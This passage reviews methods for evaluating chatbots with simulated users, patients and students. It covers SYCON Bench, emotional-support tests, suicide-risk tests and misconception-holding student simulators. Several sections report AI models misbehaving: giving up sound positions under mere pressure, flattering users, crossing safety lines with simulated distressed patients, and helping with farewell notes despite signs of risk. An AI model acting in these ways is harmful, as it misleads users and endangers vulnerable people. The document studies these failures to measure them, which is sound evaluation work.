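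Different people judged conversations of different lengths, so part of each curve may reflect differences between readers. A judge model that scores every reply avoids this problem and also records the exchange in which the behaviour first appears. But the readers were making a judgement that people make naturally, and they needed only 18 to 26 seconds per conversation on average, whereas holding one took two to four minutes.

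### Human-like behaviour after the opening

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured when chatbots first show 14 humanlike behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming to have a body and using "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations of five exchanges with each of four chatbots. The opening messages invited such behaviour, for example by asking what the chatbot had enjoyed doing as a child. Three judge models decided by majority which of 13 behaviours each reply showed, and a program counted first-person pronouns for the fourteenth.

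For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening exchange. A test of single replies would have missed those cases. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such behaviours often take several exchanges to emerge, but this result does not show that the conversation made them more likely. If a rare behaviour had the same small chance of appearing in each of five exchanges, about 80% of its first appearances would come after the opening, because four of the five exchanges do. Even with a constant 45% chance in each exchange, slightly more than half would. If only half of a rare behaviour's first appearances come after the opening, the behaviour must be more common in the opening exchange than in a typical later one, perhaps because the opening question prompted it.

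Ibrahim and colleagues also found that a reply was more likely to show human-like behaviour if the previous reply had. This fits the idea that such behaviour in one reply leads to more in the next. But some conversations, such as those about friendship, drew more of it throughout. Pooling them with conversations about travel plans would produce the same pattern even if no reply influenced the next.

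In the study, 1,101 people each talked to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. One version had instructions to behave in human-like ways often, and the other rarely. People rated the first 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25, so the behaviours that the judges counted influence how people see a chatbot. The researchers did not check whether the behaviours appear at the same point in a conversation with real users as with the simulated one.

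### Giving in to disagreement

It is easier to identify the turn at which a chatbot gives up a sound position under pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SYCON Bench, a test built around this event. It has 500 conversations of five exchanges each, and all the user's messages are prepared in advance, so no simulated partner reacts to the model. In 100 of them, the model must defend a given side of a debate while the user sends the same message four times, saying that they disagree and asking for the model's thoughts. The user never offers an argument, so only pressure could make the model change its position.

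The main score, *Turn of Flip*, is the average point at which the model first departs from the expected position. Published values range from below 1 to almost 5, so the score seems to count the replies before the departure and to be 5 for a model that never departs.

| Model | Debate | Challenging stereotypes | Correcting false assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.93 |
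| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.44 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 1.23 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 4.85 | 2.72 | 3.21 |
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 2.31 | 2.98 |

The number of exchanges a tester needs depends on the form of the behaviour as well as on the model. In debates, five exchanges are more than enough to expose the weakest model but too few to separate the best. o3-mini almost never gave in, so its score doesn't show whether it would have held out for 10 exchanges or 50. On stereotypes, where the user's messages assume something prejudiced without stating it, even o3-mini failed after two or three replies on average.

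Hong and colleagues also report how often a model that kept to the original position in its first reply did so again in its second. This gives h for the second exchange, which was about 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and zero for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, all in response to the same sentence.

The timing also depends on the judge. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with people's in the debates (a kappa of 0.92) but less well for stereotypes (0.69) and false assumptions (0.63), where a model may correct the user so gently that readers disagree about whether it did. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) adds that a change of position is a fault only if the user has given no good reason for it. Its simulated user can present new evidence, and a model that then keeps its original position fails the test. A tester who counted every change of position as flattery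 would sometimes record the behaviour as appearing too early.

### A fixed plan and an adaptive partner

Tests of emotional support give the most direct evidence that the partner affects how many turns are needed. For *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 patient profiles and had GPT-5.2 play each patient with three chatbots for up to 20 exchanges. GPT-5.2 also served as the judge, and it ended a conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a line set out in the profile, for instance by promising that the patient would definitely be fine or by agreeing to act as a therapist.

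In one version, the patient followed a prepared plan whatever the chatbot answered. In the other, the patient looked for signs of weakness in each reply and pressed on them in the next message.

| Evaluated chatbot | Crossed a line, fixed plan | Average exchange, fixed plan | Average exchange, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 98% | 9.14 | 3.64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 9.77 | 6.25 |
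| Grok-3 | 78% | 8.69 | 4.02 |
| All three | 87.3% | 9.21 | 4.64 |

With the adaptive patient, 88% of conversations ended in a violation, almost the same share as with the fixed plan, but the violations took half as long to appear. A tester who stopped at five exchanges would have found the chatbots much safer with the fixed plan, even though the results were similar over 20 exchanges.

These averages leave out the conversations without a violation. Counting those as 20 exchanges gives a *restricted mean* of about 10.6 exchanges for the fixed plan and 6.5 for the adaptive patient. The restricted mean is better for comparing chatbots, because the plain average makes a chatbot that fails rarely but early look worse than one that always fails late. For example, Grok-3 has the earliest average under the fixed plan, but it committed violations least often.

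The averages also show that h was not constant. If it had been, a final share of about 88% would put the average violation a little after the seventh exchange. Violations came later than that on average with the fixed plan, so h must have risen during the conversation, and earlier with the adaptive patient, so h must have fallen. The rise was largely due to how the plan was written. For one patient, a barista, the first six exchanges are about busy shifts, tips and trouble with a roommate.

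Both patients started from the same profile, so the experiment does not directly test Svikhnushina and Pu's claim about detail. It does show that a very detailed prompt can still slow the conversation down. Detail shortens a test only if it brings the patient to the difficult subject sooner.

Weilnhammer and colleagues looked at whole trajectories instead of first failures. They ran 810 conversations of up to 10 exchanges between adaptive partners and nine chatbots. On average, concerning behaviour increased with the number of exchanges, but individual conversations followed four patterns: it stayed low, rose gradually, rose soon after the first exchange and remained high, or rose and then fell. A first-appearance measure cannot distinguish a chatbot that makes one mistake and recovers from one that gets steadily worse, so testers who care about the difference have to let conversations continue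 after the first failure. In this study the partner could stop once it judged that the chatbot had failed, which probably hid some recoveries.

### What shorter and longer tests cost

A prompt that pushes hard for the behaviour can make it appear in fewer turns, but it may produce a failure that ordinary users would never see. To test how much depended on the partner's last message, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the message just before a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply. They regenerated the reply once after the original message and once after a calmer version, which led to a much safer reply. The chatbot had a real weakness, but how often it matters depends on how often real users write messages like the original.

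A control condition helps to separate the two. Singh and colleagues also ran the same four characters with instructions not to develop a bond with the chatbot, and compared the results. When the simulated users escalated in every way at once, six of eight chatbots encouraged their attachment significantly more than in the control conversations, based on one judge model's assessments. A second judge model's assessments led to the opposite conclusion in 10 of the 24 planned comparisons.

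An adaptive partner may also find fewer kinds of fault. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, it tended to drive each type of patient towards one dominant kind of failure, whereas the fixed plan usually brought out a greater variety over its longer conversations. A developer who wants a list of faults to repair may prefer the fixed plan, even though it is slower.

Longer conversations require more computation and give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. Each model normally has to process the whole conversation so far before writing a message. If all messages are equally long, a conversation of 20 exchanges therefore requires the models to process about 17 times as much text as one of five. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies will flag about 10% of faultless conversations after five exchanges and 33% after 20.

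The simulated partner also becomes less reliable as the conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence that models stray from their instructions within eight exchanges, and Singh and colleagues found in pilot runs that smaller models tended to break character. Even a partner that stays in character may react less and less like a person. In *PRISM-X* (2026), human users and chatbots made each other more flattering as they talked, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the chatbot's next reply became less flattering. A long simulated conversation could therefore fail to show an escalation that occurs in real ones.

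Real conversations are often short. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares 4,000 real customer-service conversations with 1,000 simulated ones. Real customers sent a median of three messages, and 24.3% sent only one. Simulated customers sent a median of six, and 25.2% reached the limit of eight. If a fault had a constant 10% chance of first appearing in each exchange, it would appear in 27% of three-exchange conversations and 57% of eight-exchange ones, so testing at the longer length would make it look about twice as common as it is for a typical customer. The simulated messages were also much longer, with a median of 111 words compared with 19, so one simulated exchange may give the chatbot as much to react to as several real ones.

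### Choosing a length with a pilot

The tester has to measure how many exchanges are enough for each behaviour, because neither the detail of the prompt nor the number of exchanges in another study determines this.

1. Define the behaviour so that a judge can recognise it in a single reply, and say what does not count, such as a change of mind after new evidence. Have people label a sample of replies to check the judge, including its rate of false alarms.
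2. Run a pilot with a limit well beyond the expected length, for example 100 conversations of up to 20 exchanges per chatbot. Cover the whole range of situations, and include a control prompt with the same character but without the pressure.
3. Record the exchange in which the behaviour first appears and the reason each conversation ended. Keep refusals apart from conversations that ended for unrelated reasons.
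4. Calculate h(t) for each exchange and plot F(T) for each chatbot. Treat the late exchanges with caution, because few conversations are left by then. If 10 remain and none shows the behaviour in the next exchange, the true h there could still be as high as 0.26.
5. Choose the shortest length that catches 90% of the cases found by the end of the pilot. If 70 conversations show the behaviour within 20 exchanges and 63 of them do so within eight, eight is enough. If the curve is still rising at the limit, extend the pilot.
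6. Use the longest of these lengths for every chatbot. Stopping each one at its own length would give some more chances to fail than others.
7. Read the simulated partner's messages up to that point. If the partner has begun to lose its role, improve the prompt or change the model before running the full test.
8. Compare the length with real use. To estimate how many users will meet the fault, weight F(T) by the share of real conversations that last T exchanges. To find out whether the fault exists at all, keep the longer test.
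9. In the full test, repeat a sample at a shorter and a longer length. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), a test of how AI tutors handle difficult students, did this with a quarter of its student categories. Success rates were 45.8%, 46.6% and 46.8% with four, six and eight turns, and the models' rankings correlated at about 0.91 between neighbouring lengths, so there the shortest version would have served almost as well.

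## Playing people who seek comfort, and people who listen

Before language models could play the person seeking comfort, people did. For *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021), crowd workers chatted as help-seekers and supporters, and the help-seekers rated how strong their emotion was. In one sample conversation, the rating fell from 5 to 2. For *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022), four graduate students studied the situations from 128 of these conversations, acted them out with pairs of chatbots and chose the better chatbot in each pair. ESC-Eval (2024) instead used a language model trained to play the help-seeker. Like DEP, most newer tests prompt a general model, but they tell it far more about the person it plays.

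These evaluations differ in what counts as success. *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, from the Chinese company Tencent, measures whether the simulated person feels better. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) measures whether the chatbot behaves as a good therapist would. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) measures only whether the chatbot responds safely to someone who may be suicidal.

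| | *Sentient Agent as a Judge* | Pombal and colleagues | Belli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person played | Someone who wants a heart-to-heart talk | A therapy patient with depressive or anxious symptoms | A chatbot user with high, medium, low or no suicide risk |
| Who wrote the role | A language model, from lists of traits, remarks, themes and hidden wishes | A language model, from sampled attributes and a prompt designed by psychologists | Clinicians and language models, with a final check by clinicians |
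| Number of roles | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Length | Until the person is fully satisfied or fed up | 10 exchanges | At most 30 turns |
| Who scores | The simulated person | A separate judge model, on five scales from 1 to 6 | A separate judge model, through up to 35 questions |

### A feeling with a number

The role in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* has four parts: a persona, a background event, an open goal and a hidden intention. The open goal is always a heart-to-heart talk. The hidden intention is one of eight, such as getting advice that works, receiving sincere praise for something specific, or having someone listen. The simulated person can hint at this intention but can't state it, so the chatbot has to work it out. The background also describes which kinds of reply would please or annoy this person.

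After each reply from the chatbot, the model playing the person receives two prompts. The first asks what the chatbot meant, whether the reply suits the hidden intention, and what the person thinks and feels about it. The model then gives a change, Δ, between −10 and +10, and a program updates the emotion score e:

new e = old e + Δ

With the second prompt, the model writes the person's next message in a mood that fits the new score. The mood is negative from 10 up to 40, neutral from 40 up to 70, and positive from 70. At 100 the person says thank you and leaves, and below 10 the person simply leaves. The last score is the chatbot's result.

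In a published example, a collector with a score of 40 says that something feels missing despite all the events they attend. GPT-4o's reply suggests they may be looking for a deeper connection, and the score rises to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply compares the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score drops to 30. From 40, a chatbot needs at least six replies to reach 100 and at least four to make the person leave, so DEP's three exchanges would be too few for either.

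In an invented example, the language model plays an anxious tenant whose landlord is selling the building. The tenant's hidden intention is to have someone listen, and the score starts at 40.

| What the chatbot does | The tenant's private reaction | Change | Score | The tenant's next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists tenants' rights and recommends a housing adviser | It's solving this before it has heard it | −7 | 33 | Curt: they have already looked up their rights |
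| Apologises for rushing and asks what the past week has been like | That's a question I can answer | +8 | 41 | Longer: they lie awake, and their mother lives downstairs |
| Remarks that the tenant is worrying for two people, and leaves room for more | It noticed the part about Mum | +9 | 50 | They admit that they haven't told her yet |

If the tenant had secretly wanted practical advice, the same first reply might have raised the score, and the third might have lowered it.

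Scores for the 18 models in the study ranged widely. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged 79.9, fully satisfying the simulated person in 51 of 100 conversations and driving them away in 4. Qwen2.5-72B averaged 19.1, fully satisfying the person in 4 conversations and driving them away in 70.

It is less clear how closely these numbers follow human feelings. The study reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and a standard questionnaire on relationship quality. But DeepSeek-V3 both played the simulated person and filled in the questionnaire, using the private thoughts it had written for that person just before choosing each change in the score. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

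The check with people is more informative. Four annotators read 100 points in the conversations and judged whether the person's mood should rise or fall. The model agreed with each of them 85.3% of the time on average, while they agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. This agreement supports the direction of the model's mood changes, but not their size. The annotators were also imagining someone else's distress.

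The emotion score depends heavily on which model plays the person. When GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V3, the average score rose from 46.5 to 64.8, partly because the person GPT-4o played was satisfied with replies like "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the chatbots changed much less, with rank correlations of at least 0.84 between any two models in the role. Emotion scores can therefore help compare chatbots that talked to the same simulated person, but a score of 60 out of 100 means little by itself.

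A high score doesn't always mean good support. In 11 of the 100 scenarios, the person wants to hear that they did nothing wrong. A chatbot can raise its score by saying so, whether or not it is true, so this part of the test rewards flattery.

### Patients designed with psychologists

Pombal and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the chatbot's conduct instead of the patient's mood. Their scales cover clinical skill, ethics, understanding of the patient, the working relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as wordiness. One psychologist who read the conversations complained that "the AI kept patients in their comfort zone" and so encouraged them to avoid difficult feelings. The same conversations might have raised a simulated person's emotion score.

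To build a patient, a program samples attributes such as age, personality and symptoms, and GPT-5 Chat turns them into a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the request for help. Without this story, the simulated patients kept getting the same few generic backgrounds. Psychologists designed the prompts by testing them on language models. They also added instructions on writing style. Without these instructions, the patient's messages were almost ten times as long as a person's.

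Ten psychologists played patients from 20 of these profiles in 25-minute chats. The researchers had GPT-5 Chat write messages for the same patients, converted all the messages into lists of numbers, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE. The model's messages were closer to the psychologists' with the full prompt than with any of three reduced prompts. This evidence is limited because t-SNE preserves which points are neighbours but distorts longer distances. The psychologists were also acting, so the comparison did not include messages from real patients.

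Four psychologists also scored 60 conversations to check the judge model. When two chatbots had talked to the same patient, the judge gave the higher score to the chatbot with the higher average score from the psychologists 67% of the time. Guessing would match about 50% of the time. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of the other three 59% to 68% of the time. The judge is therefore about as good as another psychologist, but psychologists often disagree about which conversation was better.

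None of the 12 models, all from 2025, averaged above 3.83 out of 6. They did worse when patients were severely ill or when the conversation was twice as long.

### People at risk of suicide

Pombal and colleagues left out patients in immediate danger because, in early trials, both the simulated patients and the chatbots either gave uniformly safe responses or refused to continue, so scores differed little between chatbots. Belli and colleagues, most of whom work at the mental-health company Spring Health, built their test for people at risk. They consider it ethically questionable to have people act as suicidal users, so simulating these users has an ethical benefit as well as saving money.

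Clinicians assigned 30 of the 100 simulated users a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 no risk. The researchers assigned the other characteristics at random, including age, isolation and how openly the person talks about suicide. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 supplied biographical details and typical phrases, and clinicians checked the result. The researchers left out race and kept names out of the prompt because either might lead a model to play a stereotype.

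The first simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their moods between asterisks and, like DEP's speaker, thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers added style instructions and told the simulated users to leave once they expected nothing more useful from the chatbot. Many conversations then ended in apparent frustration.

The judge model works through a flow chart of mostly yes-or-no questions. They cover whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and is clear about the limits of AI. In each of these five areas, the questions start with the most serious faults and stop at the first one found, so a developer can see what went wrong.

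Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version with ten profiles. Six clinicians rated 90 conversations, with three rating each one. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77, and the main judge model's agreement with their majority rating was 0.81. In half of the conversations, this judge found that the chatbot had seriously failed to check whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. The study's four judge models missed 15% to 23% of the ratings in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. The clinicians all worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring rules, so outside clinicians might agree less.

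The simulated users did less well than the judge. On a five-point scale, the clinicians gave them an average of 3.4 for realism as people with mental-health problems and 2.9 for realism in how they communicated. The most common complaint was repetition. The clinicians' impression of a user's suicide risk matched the level specified in the prompt in 71.6% of ratings. In most of the others, the user seemed less at risk than intended.

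The simulated users talked about suicide as openly as the prompt specified in only 36.5% of ratings. This is barely more than the one third expected from choosing at random among three equally common levels of openness. It is a serious weakness, because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest for a chatbot to recognise.

Other organisations now use the method on a large scale. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the non-profit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, and measured 14 kinds of behaviour in dozens of models. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but most would still help with a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. A simulated user who asks only for comfort would not have exposed this fault, so testers also need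 simulated users who ask for help with an ordinary-looking task.

AI developers also report tests in this area. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes user-wellbeing evaluations, and in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic rates the model about level with its predecessors on wellbeing requests. Anthropic explains separately that it runs its suicide and self-harm tests without Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions the model normally receives, to show the model's underlying tendencies. Belli and colleagues similarly judge only the chatbot's text, ignoring pop-up warnings and any human follow-up.

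Both choices test the model alone, but people use a finished product with extra safeguards. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines one such product, a mental-health chatbot called Ash, and checks the risk estimates from its test sets against 20,000 real conversations.

### When the model plays the listener

A tester needs a simulated listener when the chatbot being evaluated plays someone in distress. Most such chatbots are simulated patients that student counsellors practise on. The test measures whether the chatbot plays a believable patient, who tells a consistent story, reveals things at a natural pace and reacts to what the listener says.

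A listener's prompt can follow the one that *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) gives the supporter in ESC-Eval. The ESC-Eval prompt lists what the supporter can do, such as ask for details, paraphrase, name a feeling, affirm a strength or make a suggestion. It allows personal stories only from the supporter's assigned background and forbids diagnoses.

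When simulated patients are being tested, the listener should do less. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) had one simulated therapist talk to four kinds of simulated patient for 15 exchanges each. The therapist's prompt prohibited it from teaching techniques or pushing for a resolution, so if a patient still solved a lifelong problem within the session, the flaw was most likely in the patient simulation.

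The choice of listener may not matter much for ranking simulated patients. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) ranked 14 versions of a depressed patient, then repeated the test with a different model as the counsellor. Versions with close scores moved by at most two places.

Still, a simulated listener differs from a human one. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians and a language model interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. The clinicians asked no question in 9% of their messages, but the model asked one in every message, so its patients never had to decide whether to keep talking unprompted.

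Some researchers therefore use human listeners. *Beyond Prompt* (2026) simulates patients with cognitive impairment and pairs them with human therapists as well as with GPT-5. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) reuses counsellors' messages from recorded sessions to test when a simulated client resists. Recorded messages are easy to repeat, but they can't respond to anything new the client says.

Tests with a simulated listener are rarer because most chatbots people use are meant to help, and few need to play someone in distress convincingly. These tests are also harder to score. A tester can judge a supportive chatbot partly by how its conversation partner reacts, but a simulated patient has to resemble real patients, whose therapy sessions are private. Hoang and colleagues therefore had to use crowdsourced and acted conversations as their human standard.

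### Too articulate, too open, too quick to improve

Simulated listeners are useful for testing the method itself, because a simulated patient who doesn't convince clinicians may also be unsuitable for testing a supportive chatbot. Hoang and colleagues had seven language models play patients using two existing sets of instructions, then compared the results with the human conversations they had taken the patients' profiles from.

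| | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64 to 319, depending on the version |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15 to 28 |
| Still stuck on the problem | Over 40% throughout the first 16 exchanges | Few after about the third exchange |
| Emotionally neutral messages | About 30–50% at any point | Hardly any after the first exchange |

The simulated patients moved quickly from despair to insight and optimism. They used words typical of depression in more of their messages than people did, but their messages were long and these words made up only a small part of the text. Larger models were not reliably better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came closer to the human conversations than the larger gpt-oss-120b with both sets of instructions.

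Crowd workers and actors may write shorter messages than patients would, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But 20 mental-health professionals who read the simulated conversations had similar objections. They found the less realistic patients too polished, too self-aware, and too ready to propose their own coping strategies. When two versions were at least four places apart in the ranking, the professionals' majority choice matched the ranking 92% of the time.

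The evidence that simulated patients are too open is more mixed. One of the psychologists working with Pombal and colleagues found the patient "too easy to work with" because it shared information quickly and accepted suggestions at once. But in the study by Bentley and colleagues, when simulated users missed their intended level of openness, they were too guarded almost as often as too open. Of the six clinicians in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, four called the patients moderately realistic, one slightly and one very. Four of the six noticed that the patients were guarded, played down their problems or showed little emotion, as the prompts specified.

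Psychologists had designed the prompt for the patient who was too easy to work with, so having clinicians write or check the profile doesn't solve the problem by itself. Pombal and colleagues found that detailed profiles could also produce caricatures. For example, a 60-year-old lawyer with one traumatic case in his past always sounded ominous. When they added more style rules, the patients became alike, with none of them sharing anything, for instance.

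Sabour and colleagues instead control which parts of the profile go into the model's prompt. Basic facts and the current complaint are always included. They divide the rest into separate memories, each with a minimum level of trust on a scale from 1 to 4. For example, a memory of a childhood rejection requires much more trust than one about trouble getting out of bed.

The patient's trust starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a model raises or lowers it by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the therapist's behaviour. A memory with a threshold of 3.5 stays hidden until the therapist has given at least two strongly helpful replies. If the therapist asks about it too early, the model playing the patient is given only the information that the topic is uncomfortable. The patient may then change the subject, give a minimal answer or become defensive.

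The researchers had all four kinds of patient play an older woman in conflict with her partner. A patient built with an earlier method revealed her fear of upsetting him by the fourth exchange and was suggesting her own solution by the seventh. In the fourth exchange, the patient with hidden memories asked to change the subject. She backed away again in the seventh and only later asked for help understanding her self-doubt.

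Raters with a background in psychology scored 20 conversations with each kind of patient, without knowing which was which. They gave the new patients 4.15 out of 5 for realism, compared with 3.52 for the best of the earlier ones. When the researchers put the whole profile back into the prompt, the rating for believable resistance fell from 3.82 to 2.78. This suggests that a model has trouble withholding information in its prompt, even when instructed to.

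GPT-5.4, the judge model, often disagreed with these raters. It gave higher scores on all five scales to a version without the steps that choose the patient's reaction and behaviour, while the human raters scored that version lower on all five. A developer who relied on the judge model would have removed those steps, even though they made the patient more believable to people.

Greater realism can also make the patient a better test. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) takes its profiles from counselling sessions with human clients. Compared with clients built from generic profiles, these clients were less prone to revealing information too early and made it easier to tell good counselling from bad. *SimAI* (2026) represents the patient as a network in which events, thoughts, feelings and behaviour trigger one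 another. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed its patients and rated them more authentic, on average, than patients built with the comparison methods.

All these ratings measure whether a simulated patient seems plausible to an observer. *The Average Patient* (2026) argues that such ratings do not show whether simulated patients answer as real ones do, and tests their answers to questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, a standard measure of depression. A simulated patient could convince a clinician in conversation and still report a combination of symptoms that few real patients have.

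## Playing students and teachers

A simulated student has to be wrong in a specific way, whereas a simulated patient can be vague about what is wrong and still give a supportive chatbot something to respond to. A simulated student used to test a chatbot that tutors children in arithmetic must hold a particular false belief, make the mistakes that follow from it, and give up the belief only when the tutor has addressed it. Otherwise, a tutor that finds the cause of a mistake scores no better than one that only points out the mistake.

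*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) traces the study of students' mistakes back to early diagnostic models of procedural "bugs", faulty steps that a student repeats consistently. To collect examples of good teaching, *MathDial* (2023) had human teachers tutor a language model playing a student through maths word problems in 2,861 conversations. According to *Intent Matters* (2025), the model's prompt contained a student profile and a typical error, and the teachers had to label each teaching move before writing it. Models trained on these conversations got students to solve problems about as often as ChatGPT did, and gave away the solution less often. But the errors in the prompts came from language models' own attempts at the problems, so children might not make the same ones.

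### One misconception, worked through

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, study simulated children with whom teachers practise. One of these children, a third-grader called Raphael, doesn't understand borrowing. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever number it belongs to. For a subtraction abc − def, where each letter is a digit, his answer has the digits

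|a − d|, |b − e|, |c − f|

The bars mean he ignores the sign. For 325 − 74, he gets |3 − 0|, |2 − 7| and |5 − 4|, so he writes 351 instead of 251.

The tester can use this rule to predict the student's answer to every new problem. Raphael should answer 150 to 120 − 70, and "I don't know" would be as much of a lapse as the correct answer, 50. He should get 386 − 74 right, because no column needs borrowing. His profile also limits what else he knows. For instance, he has memorised subtractions up to 20 but can't check an answer by adding.

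How a student should react to a tutor depends on what the tutor tells them. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of feedback. *Targeted* feedback addresses the student's actual misconception, *misaligned* feedback addresses a different one, and *generic* feedback only states that the answer is wrong. In this invented example, a student with Raphael's misconception has given 63 as the answer to 82 − 25.

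| Feedback from the tutor | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Generic: "That's not right. Try again." | "I still get 63. 5 take away 2 is 3, and 8 take away 2 is 6." | "Oh, I forgot to borrow. It's 57." |
| Misaligned: "Check that you've lined up the tens and the ones." | "They are lined up. It's still 63." | "You're right, it's 57." |
| Targeted: "You have 2 ones and need to take away 5. Could one of the 8 tens help?" | "So I'd have 12 ones, and 12 take away 5 is 7. Then 7 tens take away 2 tens. Is it 57?" | "I like my way. It's 63." |

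The answer 57 is a fault in the first two rows and the right response in the third, so a tester can't judge the student by correctness alone. The stubborn reply in the last row would suit Raphael. His profile has him go back to his own method even after a lesson on borrowing, because the teachers are practising how to find out what a child thinks. But a student who can never learn is useless for comparing how well tutors explain borrowing, because every tutor would fail.

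### Why the right answer slips out

A model prompted to play a child who can't subtract is still able to subtract. Xu and colleagues call it *competence leakage* when a simulated child shows knowledge or skill beyond its profile. They analysed 3,339 replies from simulated children in 130 conversations with human teachers, selected because each contained at least one departure from the child's profile. They found 488 departures, or about one for every seven replies. Ordinary conversations would contain fewer.

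In the subtraction scenario, 66.9% of the departures showed knowledge that the child shouldn't have. For example, when a teacher took 30 apples from 325, one simulated child gave the correct answer, 295, although Raphael's method gives 315. In another 12.4%, the child noticed his own error or learned something he wasn't supposed to learn. Too much ability was the most common kind of departure in all three scenarios studied, although it accounted for at most 44% of departures in a scenario about addition for younger children.

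Xu and colleagues then took cases where GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and gave it the teacher's question again in four ways. The second scenario in the table is about a fifth-grader who insists on comparing all five properties of a mystery powder before naming it.

| How the model received the question | Departed from the profile, subtraction | Departed from the profile, mystery powder |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
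| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After the earlier conversation, replayed as messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new conversation in which the model wrote all the child's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Testing with single questions would therefore make this simulated child look more reliable than it is in conversation. The replayed conversations can contain earlier lapses, and copying these may partly explain the two highest rates. The last row avoids this problem, but its difference from the single-question rate is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 20 cases in one scenario and 17 in the other, each run three times, so a difference of 8 or 12 points could be due to chance.

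Do and colleagues measured how readily simulated students accept a correction. They told seven models to play a student who had given a certain wrong answer, then gave them one of the three kinds of feedback. If F is the share of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted (T), misaligned (M) or generic (G) feedback, the *Selective Flip Score* is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G) / 2

A student who learns only from the right explanation scores 1. A student who accepts every explanation, or none, scores 0. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems.

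| Model playing the student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems, even when the prompt told it to consider whether the feedback was relevant. The students rarely just agreed with the tutor and usually gave a plausible explanation of the correction, which suggests that the model had solved the problem again by itself. Even a tutor that only replied "wrong, try again" would therefore appear to teach such students very well.

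No real students took the same test, but a realistic score is probably below 1, because some students would find a careless slip when told to try again. The prompt also gave the models only the wrong answer and not the misconception behind it. Working out why the student was wrong made the task harder than playing Raphael.

### Keeping the student wrong

Raphael's profile already writes the misconception into the prompt in detail, including sentences for him to use when a teacher tries to explain borrowing. A more reliable method than prompting alone is to have a program do the arithmetic instead of the model. MalruleLib, a collection described in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, stores misconceptions as programs that carry out the wrong procedure step by step. A tester could use one of these programs to compute Raphael's answer and have the model only put it into words.

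Using a weaker model to play a student helps less than one might expect. Llama-3.1-8B stayed wrong more often after generic feedback, but it seems this was mostly because it couldn't find the right answer, so its mistakes would depend on its own gaps rather than the student's. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, more capable models generally kept to the profile better, although the tests used cases where GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage. In conversations, GPT-5.5 departed from the profile more often with high reasoning effort than without reasoning.

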